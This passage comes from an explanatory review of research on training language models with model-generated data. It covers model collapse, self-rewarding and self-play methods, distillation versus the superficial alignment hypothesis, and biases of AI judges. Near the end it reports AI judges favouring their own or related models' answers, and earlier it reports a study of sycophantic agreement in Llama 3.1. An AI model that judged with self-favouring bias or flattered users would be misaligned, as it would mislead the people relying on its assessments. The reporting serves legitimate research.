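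The decline was minor when each generation also trained on a random tenth of the original data, although those models trained for twice as many passes. The experiment may also exaggerate the danger because the models generated text by searching for highly probable continuations, which loses rare content faster than random sampling does. It also did not filter the generated text for quality.

### Should new data replace the old?

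In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared two ways of using model-generated data: replacing the earlier training data and adding to it. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so even the "real" data was generated. When each new dataset replaced the last, the error on unseen stories rose from one generation to the next. When all the earlier data was kept, the error stayed level or fell. The larger amount of data doesn't fully explain the difference, because models still got worse, though more slowly, when the old data was replaced with equally large generated datasets.

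They also worked out the effect exactly for linear regression. If the first model has an error of c, the expected error of the nth model is

replacing: c × n

adding: c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The sum in the second line never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. For the tenth model, the error is 10c if new data replaces the old data and 1.55c if it is added to the old data. When data is added, the newest data makes up only 1/n of the total, so its random errors shift the model 1/n as far and add 1/n² as much to the squared error.

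Although the error is limited, the tenth model is still 55 percent worse than the first, which was trained only on real data. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) also warns that accumulating generated data can leave a model worse than one trained on real data alone. Another remedy, according to *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025), is to add new real data in every round.

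### Can a model grade its own work?

Two early projects relied on a model's ability to judge its own answers. *SELF* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) started with the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna and about 5,500 mathematics problems. Vicuna answered each problem, then GPT-4 criticized the answer and corrected it if necessary. Fine-tuning on these examples taught Vicuna to criticize and correct its own answers. It then answered new problems, criticized and rewrote its answers, and was trained on the ones it judged correct.

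Over three rounds, the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, rose from 25.4 percent to 27.7, then 28.7, then 29.6. The later gains were smaller even though those rounds used more problems. Lu and colleagues suggest stopping when rewriting no longer improves the model's answers. Rewriting still added 1.7 points after the third round, so the method had not reached its limit.

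The filter was much weaker than the one in the example above. In the first round, it cut the number of training answers from about 4,000 to 1,800 and raised the share that were correct from 29.9 to 44.1 percent, so it kept about two thirds of the right answers and over a third of the wrong ones. Filtering raised the student's test score by only 0.8 points.

The gains depended heavily on GPT-4's criticism. When the weaker GPT-3.5 wrote the criticisms and corrections, the first round of self-training added 0.3 points instead of 2.3. Much of Vicuna's ability to recognize mistakes evidently came from the stronger model.

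In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained a model using its own scores as the reward. They first fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 3,200 human-written pairs from OpenAssistant and 1,630 examples of grading that agreed with human rankings. The model then wrote four answers to each new instruction and scored them from 0 to 5. The researchers paired the best answer with the worst and trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other.

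| Model | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Agreement with human rankings | Average answer length (characters) | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning on the seeds | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1,092 | 60.3% |
| After one round of self-rewarding | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1,552 | 59.3% |
| After two rounds | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2,552 | 57.7% |

The win rate doubled, but so did the length of the answers, which may have affected GPT-4's judgments. The researchers also preferred the later models' answers in a blind test of only 50 instructions. The models got slightly worse at mathematics, and the researchers conclude that the training mainly helps a model use its existing knowledge. Each of the two rounds added about five points to the win rate, so the gains hadn't leveled off when the experiment ended, though Yuan and colleagues expect that they eventually would.

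The model also had outside help. Meta's assistant Llama 2 Chat wrote the new instructions, and the model learned most of its grading skill from people. The grading examples raised its agreement with human rankings from 65.1 to 78.7 percent, while self-training added only three percentage points.

*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) observes that self-rewarding methods do poorly in mathematics and has the model judge each step of a solution instead. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyzes a version in which the reward for a response is the log of the probability that the model already gives it. This reward makes likely answers likelier, which helps when the model's most likely answer is right but reinforces the mistake when it is wrong.

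### Can a model set its own problems?

A program can easily compare two numerical answers, but nobody knows the right answer to a problem that a model has just made up. In *CoT-Self-Instruct* (Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025), a model read two seed problems, reasoned step by step, and wrote a new problem with an answer. The model then solved the problem several more times without seeing its earlier reasoning. A program kept the problem only if the most common of these new answers matched the original one.

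Agreement among a model's answers is helpful but doesn't guarantee that the answer is right, because voting removes occasional mistakes but reinforces habitual ones. Suppose a model solves a problem correctly 60 percent of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. The majority of five attempts will be right 68 percent of the time. If the model is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority will be right 32 percent of the time.

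The researchers used the data for reinforcement learning, rewarding the student, the base version of Qwen3-4B, when its final answer matched the generated one. The scores are averages over three mathematics tests and one science test.

| Training data | Examples | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 36.1% |
| Seed problems, with DeepSeek-R1's answers | 893 | 44.6% |
| Self-Instruct | 5,000 | 42.7% |
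| Self-Instruct problems, with reasoning before the answers | 5,000 | 49.5% |
| CoT-Self-Instruct, unfiltered | 5,000 | 53.0% |
| CoT-Self-Instruct, filtered | 2,926 | 57.2% |
| CoT-Self-Instruct, filtered | 10,000 | 58.7% |

Reasoning before writing the answer made a large difference, and reasoning about the problem added another 3.5 points. But the finished Qwen3-4B assistant wrote this data, so the base model was partly learning from a better-trained related model. Yu and colleagues report similar trends when the base model wrote the data. They generated data only once, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen over many rounds.

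Self-play systems repeat the cycle by training one model both to set problems and to solve them. In Absolute Zero, a system from 2025, the model may write a short program and an input, then try to predict the output. Running the program gives the right answer, whatever the model predicted. If the model solves a problem in a share s of its attempts, the reward for setting it is 1 − s, except that the reward is zero if every attempt fails. For example, the reward is 0.75 for a problem that the model solves a quarter of the time. This encourages the model to keep setting problems that are difficult but solvable.

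SPIN, an earlier form of self-play, trains a model to prefer human answers to its own. Yuan and colleagues note that the model can't improve further once its answers are as good as the human ones.

These methods differ in how much they depend on a model's opinion, both in training and in testing:

| Method | What guides the training | What measures the result |
|---|---|---|
| SELF (mathematics) | The model's own verdict on its answers | Known answers |
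| Self-Rewarding Language Models | The model's own scores | Mostly GPT-4's preferences |
| CoT-Self-Instruct, reasoning | Agreement among the model's answers | Known answers |
| CoT-Self-Instruct, open-ended requests | A reward model's scores | GPT-4 models' preferences |
| Absolute Zero | The results of running code | Known answers and programming tests |

The gains in reasoning are therefore better established than those in open-ended writing, even where the training data itself contains errors.

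### Which data should come next?

As a model learns, data that suited it in one round may be too easy in the next. In *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models*, Kessler, Xia and colleagues (2025) selected, in each round, the 1,000 seed problems on which the current student model was least confident in its answers. A stronger teacher model, usually GPT-4o, wrote a new problem and solution based on each seed, and the researchers retrained the student on all the data generated so far.

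Choosing the seeds at random is equivalent to generating all the data in advance. On four sets of mathematics and logic problems, it took 33 to 100 percent more examples to reach the same accuracy as choosing seeds by a simple measure of uncertainty. Using a model to identify the student's weak answers took much more computation than the uncertainty measure and generally worked no better. New problems often differed in difficulty from their own seeds, but harder sets of seeds led to harder sets of problems.

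In July 2026, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, applied a similar idea to questions that the student writes itself. They had noticed that average scores could hide a decline. After training on accumulated generated data, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 improved at problems about money and data, where it was already strong, but got worse at algebra and scheduling. Their method, KITE, tries to prevent this. Each round has four steps:

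1. A statistical model from educational testing estimates which skills the student lacks, based on the problems it gets right and wrong.
2. The student writes 2,000 questions that target those skills. The sampling favors less likely words more than usual, for variety.
3. The student answers each question ten times, and the program measures how much the answers differ in meaning. It selects 500 questions from the middle 60 percent. Below that range, the question is probably too easy or the student is confidently wrong. Above it, the question may be too hard to learn from.
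4. GPT-5 mini checks the answers, and the researchers retrain the original model on the human data plus all the examples so far.

The table shows average accuracy on four reasoning tests after five rounds. The Self-Instruct and KITE models trained on the same human data and the same number of added examples.

| Model | Before training | Human data only | With Self-Instruct | With KITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
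| Qwen3 4B | 71.1% | 71.9% | 71.5% | 72.9% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 59.5% | 60.7% | 60.0% | 61.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 46.3% | 47.5% | 46.7% | 48.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.5% | 44.6% | 43.9% | 45.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 57.2% | 58.5% | 57.6% | 59.2% |

For all five models, adding Self-Instruct data gave worse results than using the human data alone. KITE beat the human data by 0.7 to 1.0 points and also had a higher average than two more recent methods. The gains are clearest on GSM8K, while those on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, could be due to chance. Targeting weak skills was the most important part of KITE. Without it, the Llama 3 8B average fell to 43.2 percent, slightly below its starting point.

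GPT-5 mini's corrections may contribute to KITE's advantage. Luo and colleagues argue that they can't explain it, because GPT-5 mini also checked the answers for the rival methods. But KITE selects questions on which the student is unsure, and a stronger model's corrections are probably most valuable on those questions. The researchers acknowledge an element of distillation and describe their work as a study of self-generated instructions rather than fully independent self-improvement.

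The researchers continued with Llama 3.2 3B for nine rounds. Its scores kept rising on every test, but by less and less. They consider this consistent with a 2026 finding by Roe and colleagues that repeatedly fine-tuning a model on its own output mostly leaves its behavior stable.

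## Does the student gain the teacher's ability or only its manner?

A model that trains on its own output needs new information from somewhere else to improve much. A stronger teacher can provide it, but the student sees only the teacher's text. It may learn to write answers that look like the teacher's without gaining the ability to work them out. Alpaca was an early warning. People found it about as good as its teacher, although it apparently made things up more often. Two months later, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested the problem systematically in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*.

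### Copying ChatGPT

The researchers trained students from three base models, GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and two sizes of LLaMA (7 and 13 billion). They used text that ChatGPT had already written for other people, including about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations, 27,000 answers from a public collection that compares ChatGPT with human experts, and 10,000 exchanges with bots on Discord. The amount of training data ranged from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens.

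About 70 crowd workers then compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model had written each answer. They rated about 70 percent of the students' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

The students did no better than their base models on MMLU (a 57-subject exam), HumanEval (programming problems) or Natural Questions (factual questions with answers in Wikipedia). More training data improved scores little and sometimes lowered them, while scores rose steadily with the size of the base model.

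Narrow training worked much better. The researchers took ten question-answer pairs from Natural Questions and had ChatGPT produce 6,000 similar ones, as in Self-Instruct. The table shows the percentage of Natural Questions that each student answered correctly, compared with 31% for ChatGPT.

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
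| 6,000 questions like those in the test | 22 | 27 |

The larger student closed 7 points of the 11-point gap between LLaMA and ChatGPT. It probably didn't do so by learning many new facts, because 6,000 questions cover very little of Wikipedia. The test accepts only an exact match with the reference answer, and the prompt for the narrow data asked ChatGPT for answers of a few words. A student that learned to chat would lose points for adding words to a correct answer. The manner of answering may therefore explain part of both the gain and the losses in this table, but it is less likely to explain the lack of progress on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

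### How the raters missed the errors

One of the prompts was a question about how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE, an early reinforcement learning algorithm. REINFORCE makes a model's actions more or less likely depending on the total reward that followed, which varies a lot by chance. Actor-critic methods add a critic, which estimates how much reward to expect, so the model learns from whether the result was better or worse than expected.

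ChatGPT's answer explains this and is mostly correct. The student's answer has the same layout, with an opening paragraph, a list of differences and a summary that begins with "Overall". But the first item in its list says that REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action, when REINFORCE has no critic. Gudibande and colleagues judged the whole answer inaccurate. A rater who didn't know the subject would have had to look it up to notice the error, and the confident tone gave no reason to. The researchers had also left out programming prompts, because crowd workers couldn't check them reliably.

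The table shows how closely the 13-billion-parameter student's style came to resemble ChatGPT's. The last column compares two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt, which gives a rough upper limit on similarity.

| Measure | Before training | 20 million tokens | 150 million tokens | ChatGPT again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
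| Has an authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

The student had learned ChatGPT's tone after 20 million tokens and most of its layout after 150 million, but its knowledge had not improved. The researchers concluded that matching ChatGPT broadly would take either an enormous and more varied dataset or a better base model. They tried only plain supervised fine-tuning on easily collected data and acknowledged that more advanced methods might do better.

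### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In the same month, *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed a general explanation for results like these. Its superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which formats to use with users. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to align a model.

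"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples to produce a model called LIMA. The researchers took 750 examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short stories, wrote 200, and adapted 50 from Super-NaturalInstructions. The prompts covered many subjects, but the answers all had the style of a helpful assistant. On 300 test prompts, crowd workers preferred LIMA's answer or saw no difference in 43 percent of comparisons with GPT-4 and 65 percent with text-davinci-003. LIMA also outperformed a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples.

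The study's best evidence comes from conversations. LIMA's original training data had none, and 45.2 percent of its turns in ten test conversations were excellent. After the researchers added 30 conversations to the data, 76.1 percent were excellent, and failures fell from 15 of 42 turns to 1 of 46. Thirty examples are too few to teach a model how to hold a conversation, so LLaMA must have had most of that ability already.

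Other parts of the evidence are weaker. The researchers found no improvement from using 16 times as much Stack Exchange data, but they measured this by having ChatGPT grade the answers for helpfulness. The main result also relies on preferences. Such tests missed the ChatGPT students' lack of knowledge, and they could also miss a gain in ability.

### Can a prompt do the same job?

If training adds only a manner, a base model with the right prompt should do about as well as an assistant. The prompts from *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* sometimes achieved this. With three examples in the prompt, Mistral 7B averaged 4.63 out of 5 in ratings by GPT models, compared with 4.44 for Mistral's assistant version. Llama 2 70B also slightly beat Meta's assistant version, but Llama 2 7B scored lower than its assistant version, 4.33 to 4.47. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following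 in LLMs?*, only Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B matched their fine-tuned versions, and the original study had used both.

The study that introduced the prompt also compared base models and assistants one token at a time. The researchers had Llama 2's assistant write an answer, then checked which token the base model would have chosen at each position after the same text. The two models agreed on 77.7 percent of tokens, and 92.2 percent of the assistant's tokens were among the base model's top three. The largest differences were in words such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry", and the differences shrank as the answer went on. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026) describes a related effect in which alignment training concentrates probability on a few of the many ways a base model could begin an answer.

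This is good evidence that the assistant's facts come from pretraining. It is weaker evidence about reasoning, because the base model always continues from text the assistant wrote and never has to work out the answer itself. The method also counts all tokens equally. A 6 percent difference in a 200-token solution is 12 tokens, and one wrong digit is enough to make a calculation wrong. The prompted models were in fact weaker than OpenAI's at programming and mathematics.

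### What would refute the hypothesis?

The words "almost entirely" leave some room for exceptions, but the hypothesis still implies things that could turn out to be false:

- Scores on tests with known answers should level off once the model has learned the form, after relatively few examples.
- Fine-tuning shouldn't produce skills that a prompt or another small adjustment can't draw out of the base model.
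- Students with the same base model should end up about equally able, however capable their teachers are.

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested the first of these. They fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, programming, instruction following, or questions that require combining several facts. Accuracy P rose with the number of examples D roughly as

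P ∝ D^(1/b)

where b depends on the model and the task. If b were 5, for instance, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by 1.58, say from 30 to 47 percent. (Growth of this kind has to end before 100 percent.) In mathematics, the models made few further gains in format after 100 examples, but their reasoning errors kept falling through all 7,500.

The researchers also trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The LIMA student solved 14.7 percent of the test problems and the GSM8K student 46.5 percent. Yet when GPT-4o, prompted as in the LIMA study, compared their answers to these problems, it preferred the LIMA student's 84.4 percent of the time and the GSM8K student's 0.24 percent.

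These results refute the claim that a few examples are enough for every task. They do less to weaken the claim about where ability comes from, because better base models stayed ahead at every amount of data. Another test by the same researchers gives the second claim some support. They wrote questions about 100 news events from after Llama 3's pretraining, and the base model answered 8 percent of the direct ones correctly. After training on reasoning problems that contained none of this news, it answered 32 percent correctly. It must have guessed better or made better use of something it already knew.

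General assistant training can also make reasoning worse. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) found that base models consistently beat their instruction-tuned versions on GSM8K when the prompt contained no solved examples. The largest drop was 32.67 percent, for Llama 3 70B. The tuned models caught up only when the prompt included examples.

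### Explanations and reasoning traces

Microsoft researchers gave an early reply to the False Promise study in June 2023 with Orca, a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA student. They trained it on about 5 million answers from ChatGPT and 1 million from GPT-4, both prompted to explain their reasoning step by step. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, Orca roughly matched ChatGPT and scored more than twice as high as Vicuna, though it remained well behind GPT-4. Style can't explain much of Orca's score, because the tasks have known answers. But Orca's instructions came from the FLAN collection of academic tasks, so it had also practiced such questions much more than Vicuna had.

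The evidence became much stronger with the students that DeepSeek trained on R1's written reasoning and released in January 2025. In DeepSeek's tests, which included programming as well as mathematics, these students reasoned better than the ordinary assistants made from the same base models (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) gives independent scores for two of the students, which started from versions of Qwen2.5-Math, a base model specialized for mathematics. All figures are percentages.

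| Test | 1.5B base | 1.5B ordinary assistant | 1.5B taught by R1 | 7B base | 7B taught by R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 11.3 | 12.0 | 28.7 | 20.7 | 52.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 5.7 | 11.7 | 22.3 | 8.7 | 39.0 |
| MATH500 | 51.7 | 74.7 | 84.9 | 64.3 | 94.1 |

On MATH500, the easiest of these tests, ordinary assistant training accounted for most of the smaller student's gain. Much of that gain could therefore come from form rather than ability. On AIME 2024, a hard competition, ordinary training added almost nothing, while training on R1's reasoning more than doubled the score. The students were released before AIME 2025 took place, so they can't have memorized its problems. AIME scores vary by about five points between runs, but the gains are much larger.

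These results contradict the prediction that the teacher shouldn't matter, as does a comparison in *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model scored 47.0 percent on AIME 2024 after reinforcement learning, and 72.6 percent when it was trained on R1's output instead. The teacher's text evidently contained methods that the smaller model hadn't found by trial and error, although it might have found them with a longer search.

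*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) tested whether a base model already has these methods. The researchers nudged a base model's internal state toward particular kinds of reasoning step, using a trained reasoning model to help choose when. For models trained by reinforcement learning, nudging 5 to 12 percent of the tokens recovered about 76 percent of the improvement from training. For models trained on R1's reasoning, it recovered far less, except with larger base models. Reinforcement learning may therefore mostly teach a model when to use skills it already has, while a teacher's reasoning may add something that small base models lack. But a failed nudge doesn't prove that the base model lacks a skill, since a different nudge might have worked.

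*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that this distinction matters more than the choice between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Either method can make existing behavior more likely or extend what a model can do. Good enough demonstrations can teach the student behavior it wouldn't have produced on its own.

In reasoning, the line between manner and ability is also less clear. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, compared a 32-billion-parameter student of R1 with much smaller models, token by token. Most of the differences were in words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively", often at the start of a sentence. A model that writes "wait" usually goes on to check its work, so words that look like style can also be part of the reasoning. An ordinary assistant and its base model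 agree more as an answer gets longer, but here the disagreement fell to about 20 percent of tokens and then rose to about 30 percent. Size alone doesn't explain this, because a small student of R1 agreed with the large one throughout.

### Why did imitation work better in 2025?

The 2023 study predicted that broad imitation would need far more data or a better base model, and the later projects had both. The study's largest dataset held 150 million tokens, a small fraction of the size of the 2025 reasoning dataset OpenThoughts 3. Qwen2.5-Math was also a much better base model for mathematics than LLaMA.

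The new data was also more narrowly targeted. The ChatGPT conversations covered a wide range of topics, while the R1 students trained mostly on problems like those in the tests. Targeted data had already worked in 2023, when training on 6,000 questions raised the score on Natural Questions.

The form of the answers probably mattered as well. A student that sees only 17 × 23 = 391 can memorize the result but learns little about multiplication. If the teacher also writes out 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 3 = 51 and 340 + 51 = 391, each step is easy enough for the student to learn and reuse. A fact such as the capital of Tanzania can't be worked out in steps, so the 2023 finding still holds best for factual knowledge, which a student has to get from pretraining or from a very large number of examples.

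These projects changed the data, the target, the reasoning and the base model together, so we can't tell from their results how much each change contributed. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) suggests that fine-tuning doesn't always have to supply the reasoning. With a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, reinforcement learning improved the reasoning after fine-tuning that taught only the form of an answer.

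### Measuring superficiality in bits

Part of the disagreement comes from vague terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities". In February 2026, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) proposed a more exact version in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They define the complexity of a task T at a score δ as the length of the shortest program that reaches the score:

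C(T, δ) = min { length(P) : score of P on T ≥ δ }

C(T, δ | θ) is defined like C(T, δ), except that the program can also use a model with weights θ, which don't count toward its length. Under the hypothesis, many useful tasks have a large C(T, δ) but a small C(T, δ | θ). For example, a program that solves school mathematics problems from scratch would be very long, since it would have to handle English as well as arithmetic, but with a good base model, a short prompt might be enough.

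The researchers looked for short programs containing a compressed prompt, compressed examples for fine-tuning the model, or a small set of extra weights. They tested three base models, none of which solved more than 29.6 percent of GSM8K's problems unaided. Olmo 3 32B solved 72.2 percent with a program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) and 78.4 percent with one of 151 kilobytes. Much longer programs hardly improved on that.

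This answers part of the objection from Raghavendra and colleagues. A model can reach most of its final score with very little information and still need a lot of data for the last few points. But the new version is hard to refute. Nobody can compute the shortest program, so the measured lengths are only upper limits, and failing to find a short program doesn't show that none exists. The researchers also set no limit on how long a program can be before the adaptation stops being superficial. For SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, the GSM8K score leveled off only at about 6 gigabytes, roughly the size of the model, so a program that long could contain a different model.

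Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared models before and after the developers' own post-training. For Olmo 3 7B, reaching the base model's best GSM8K score took about 5 million bits, while after post-training, using more than about 10,000 bits made little difference. They interpret this as post-training making existing abilities easier to reach. But the best score they could get from SmolLM3 rose from 58.4 to 82.8 percent after post-training, so post-training may also have added ability, although its data included GSM8K's training problems.

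### What changes inside the model?

Several studies from 2026 look for the answer in the models' internal workings. They compare base models with finished assistants, so their findings are more relevant to post-training in general than to generated data.

In *From Geometry to Behavior*, a different Xu (2026) studied models' habit of explaining things by analogy. He averaged a model's internal activity over prompts that ask for an analogy and subtracted the average over prompts that ask for a literal explanation. Adding the resulting direction to an assistant's activity while it answers a neutral prompt makes it use more analogies. All seven base models he examined had such a direction, but adding it did nothing useful in the base versions of Google's Gemma 2. It worked nearly as well in the base version of Qwen2.5 14B as in the assistant, probably because Qwen's pretraining already included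 instruction data. Xu concludes that instruction data makes an existing feature usable. However, the Gemma base models hardly follow instructions, which would lower their scores regardless of the effect on analogies.

Other studies also found that training adjusts machinery the base model already has:

- Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, looked at what happens when a prompt contradicts a fact the model has learned. Training kept the components that settle the conflict but shifted the balance toward the learned fact. The shift disappeared when the false claim came in a coherent passage with evidence.
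- *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examined the components that make Llama 3.1 8B agree with a user's opinion. The ten strongest early ones in the assistant had more than twice the effect they had in the base model. That comparison exaggerates the change, because it picks the components that are strongest after training. Across all the early components, the effect was about a third larger.

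*Represented but misread* (2026) found a deeper change in models asked to read a text and make a judgment about it. From the middle layers onward, the researchers could swap the internal representation of the text between a base model and its post-trained version without changing the judgment, so the model's knowledge of the text had survived. But post-training had also altered weights in the early layers and changed how the model used the text when processing the question, and the judgments got worse. The hypothesis fits what these models know about a text better than how they use it.

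## Can a chat model be judged by the model that wrote its training data?

Most of the preference judgments in this literature come from models instead of people, and the judge is often the student's teacher or a closely related model. Such a test is circular because the teacher writes the training answers, the student learns to write similar ones, and the teacher then scores them. A high score may mean that the student answers well, or only that it writes in a style that its judge scores highly.

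In an early case, the Vicuna Team announced that their model had reached more than 90 percent of ChatGPT's quality, but described the test in a footnote as "a fun and non-scientific evaluation with GPT-4". ChatGPT had written the answers in Vicuna's training data. GPT-4, another OpenAI model, wrote the 80 test questions and graded the chatbots' responses.

GPT-4 read two models' answers to each question and scored each answer out of 10. ChatGPT's scores added up to 693 and Vicuna's to 638, or 92 percent of ChatGPT's total. On 45 percent of the questions, GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

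The 92 percent is weaker evidence of Vicuna's quality than it seems. By the same arithmetic, the base model LLaMA had 74 percent of Vicuna's quality (513 against 694), although GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answers higher on more than 90 percent of the questions. Vicuna's total score also varied with the model it was compared with, from 638 against ChatGPT to 704 against Alpaca. The team noticed that GPT-4 was poor at judging programming and mathematics, and they said that the method wasn't yet rigorous. These problems with the scoring don't show whether GPT-4 favored Vicuna because Vicuna was trained on a related model's output.

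### Four biases in model judges

A judge can be unfair in several ways, and only some of them have to do with who trained whom.

| Bias | What the judge favors | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Position | The answer in a particular place, usually the first | Swap the two answers |
| Length | The longer answer | Pad an answer without adding information |
| Self-preference | Answers that the judge itself wrote | See how other judges rate the same answers |
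| Preference leakage | Answers by a student that learned from the judge or its relative | See how unrelated judges rate the same answers |

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up to the Vicuna evaluation, measured position bias in model judges. GPT-3.5 answered each question twice, and each judge saw the two answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 65 percent of the time, GPT-3.5 46 percent and Anthropic's Claude-v1 24 percent. The test was hard because the two answers were very similar.

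Some newer judges do no better. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) used judges from four families of open-weight models, and in 55.4 percent of pairs, swapping the order of the answers changed the winner. A judge choosing at random would change its verdict only half the time, so the order must have influenced many of the choices. The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and count a reversal as a tie. This cancels the bias but also discards any information the verdicts held about the quality of those answers.

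To measure length bias, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 reword each list without adding anything, then put the reworded list in front of the original. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded answer in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 preferred it in two.

### Correcting for length

The length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 come from a regression. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fitted it to the judge's past verdicts to predict the log-odds that a model wins a comparison:

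log-odds = model + φ × tanh(d / s) + instruction

The model term measures how good the model is relative to the opponent, and the instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. The difference in length between the two answers is d, and s is the standard deviation of d. The tanh function levels off, so a very large difference has little more effect than a large one. φ measures how sensitive the judge is to length for that model. To get the corrected win rate, the researchers set d to zero and average the predictions.

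Suppose the model term is −0.4, φ is 0.8, the instruction term is zero, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than its opponent's. The length term is 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61, so the log-odds are 0.21 and the predicted chance of winning is 55 percent. Without the length term, the log-odds are −0.4 and the chance is 40 percent.

The correction made the test harder to game. When Dubois and colleagues told a GPT-4 model to be concise or detailed, its win rate against its own ordinary answers ranged from 22.9 to 64.3 percent before the correction and from 41.9 to 51.6 percent after it. Across 38 models, the correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on answers from two unnamed models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though a rise of that size could be due to chance.

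The method assumes that answers must be equal in length to be compared fairly, so it can't distinguish padding from useful detail. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that length bias differs between model families, so a correction fitted to one judge may fail for another.

### Do judges prefer their own writing?

Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10 percent higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate about 25 percent higher. GPT-3.5 didn't favor itself. The researchers concluded that they had too little data to say whether the bias was real.

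More data alone wouldn't settle whether a judge is biased toward its own answers, because a strong model may prefer them simply for being better. In a study by Awuni and colleagues, a judge from Alibaba's Qwen family gave Qwen's answers 62.0 percent of the available support and answers by the other three families 46.0 percent on average, a gap of 16 points. The other families' judges also favored Qwen's answers, giving them 54.4 percent on average, so the Qwen judge's extra support was only 7.6 points.

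The Yi judge also favored answers from its own family, the weakest of the four. It gave them 49.7 percent of its support, 7.6 points more than the 42.1 percent they got from the other judges. The simple comparison doesn't show this bias because the Yi judge gave the other families' answers about the same support as Yi's. Across all four families, judges favored their own family's answers by an average of 6.7 points. The effect stayed the same when the researchers accounted for blind human ratings on part of the data, although the raters often disagreed.

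Familiarity may explain much of the preference for related models' answers. On average, a judge assigned each token of a related model's answer about twice the probability it assigned to tokens in other families' answers. Taking this into account cut the estimated effect of family by 61 percent. That doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference, since something else could make an answer both predictable and appealing. If familiarity is the cause, distillation would produce the same bias, because fine-tuning on a teacher's answers pulls the student toward text to which the teacher assigns high probability.

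Other work from 2026 is divided:

- *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tested judges on medical answers. They ranked their own answers higher than a panel of outside judges ranked the same answers. Revealing the models' names changed the effect by only about 8 percent, so hiding them is little protection.
- *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) compared ten recent judges' ratings of their own and other models' answers. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 rated their own higher, while Grok 4.3 rated its own lower. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other differences.
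- *PADMÉ* (2026) found no systematic self-preference among judges of AI agents. The gaps mostly followed the difficulty of the tasks.

Judges also make mistakes on hard questions when none of the answers is their own. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore proposes a stricter test that compares how often a judge prefers its own wrong answer with how often it prefers an equally wrong answer by a similar model. Some judges probably favor their own writing, but raw comparisons don't reliably show which ones or by how much.

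### Preference leakage

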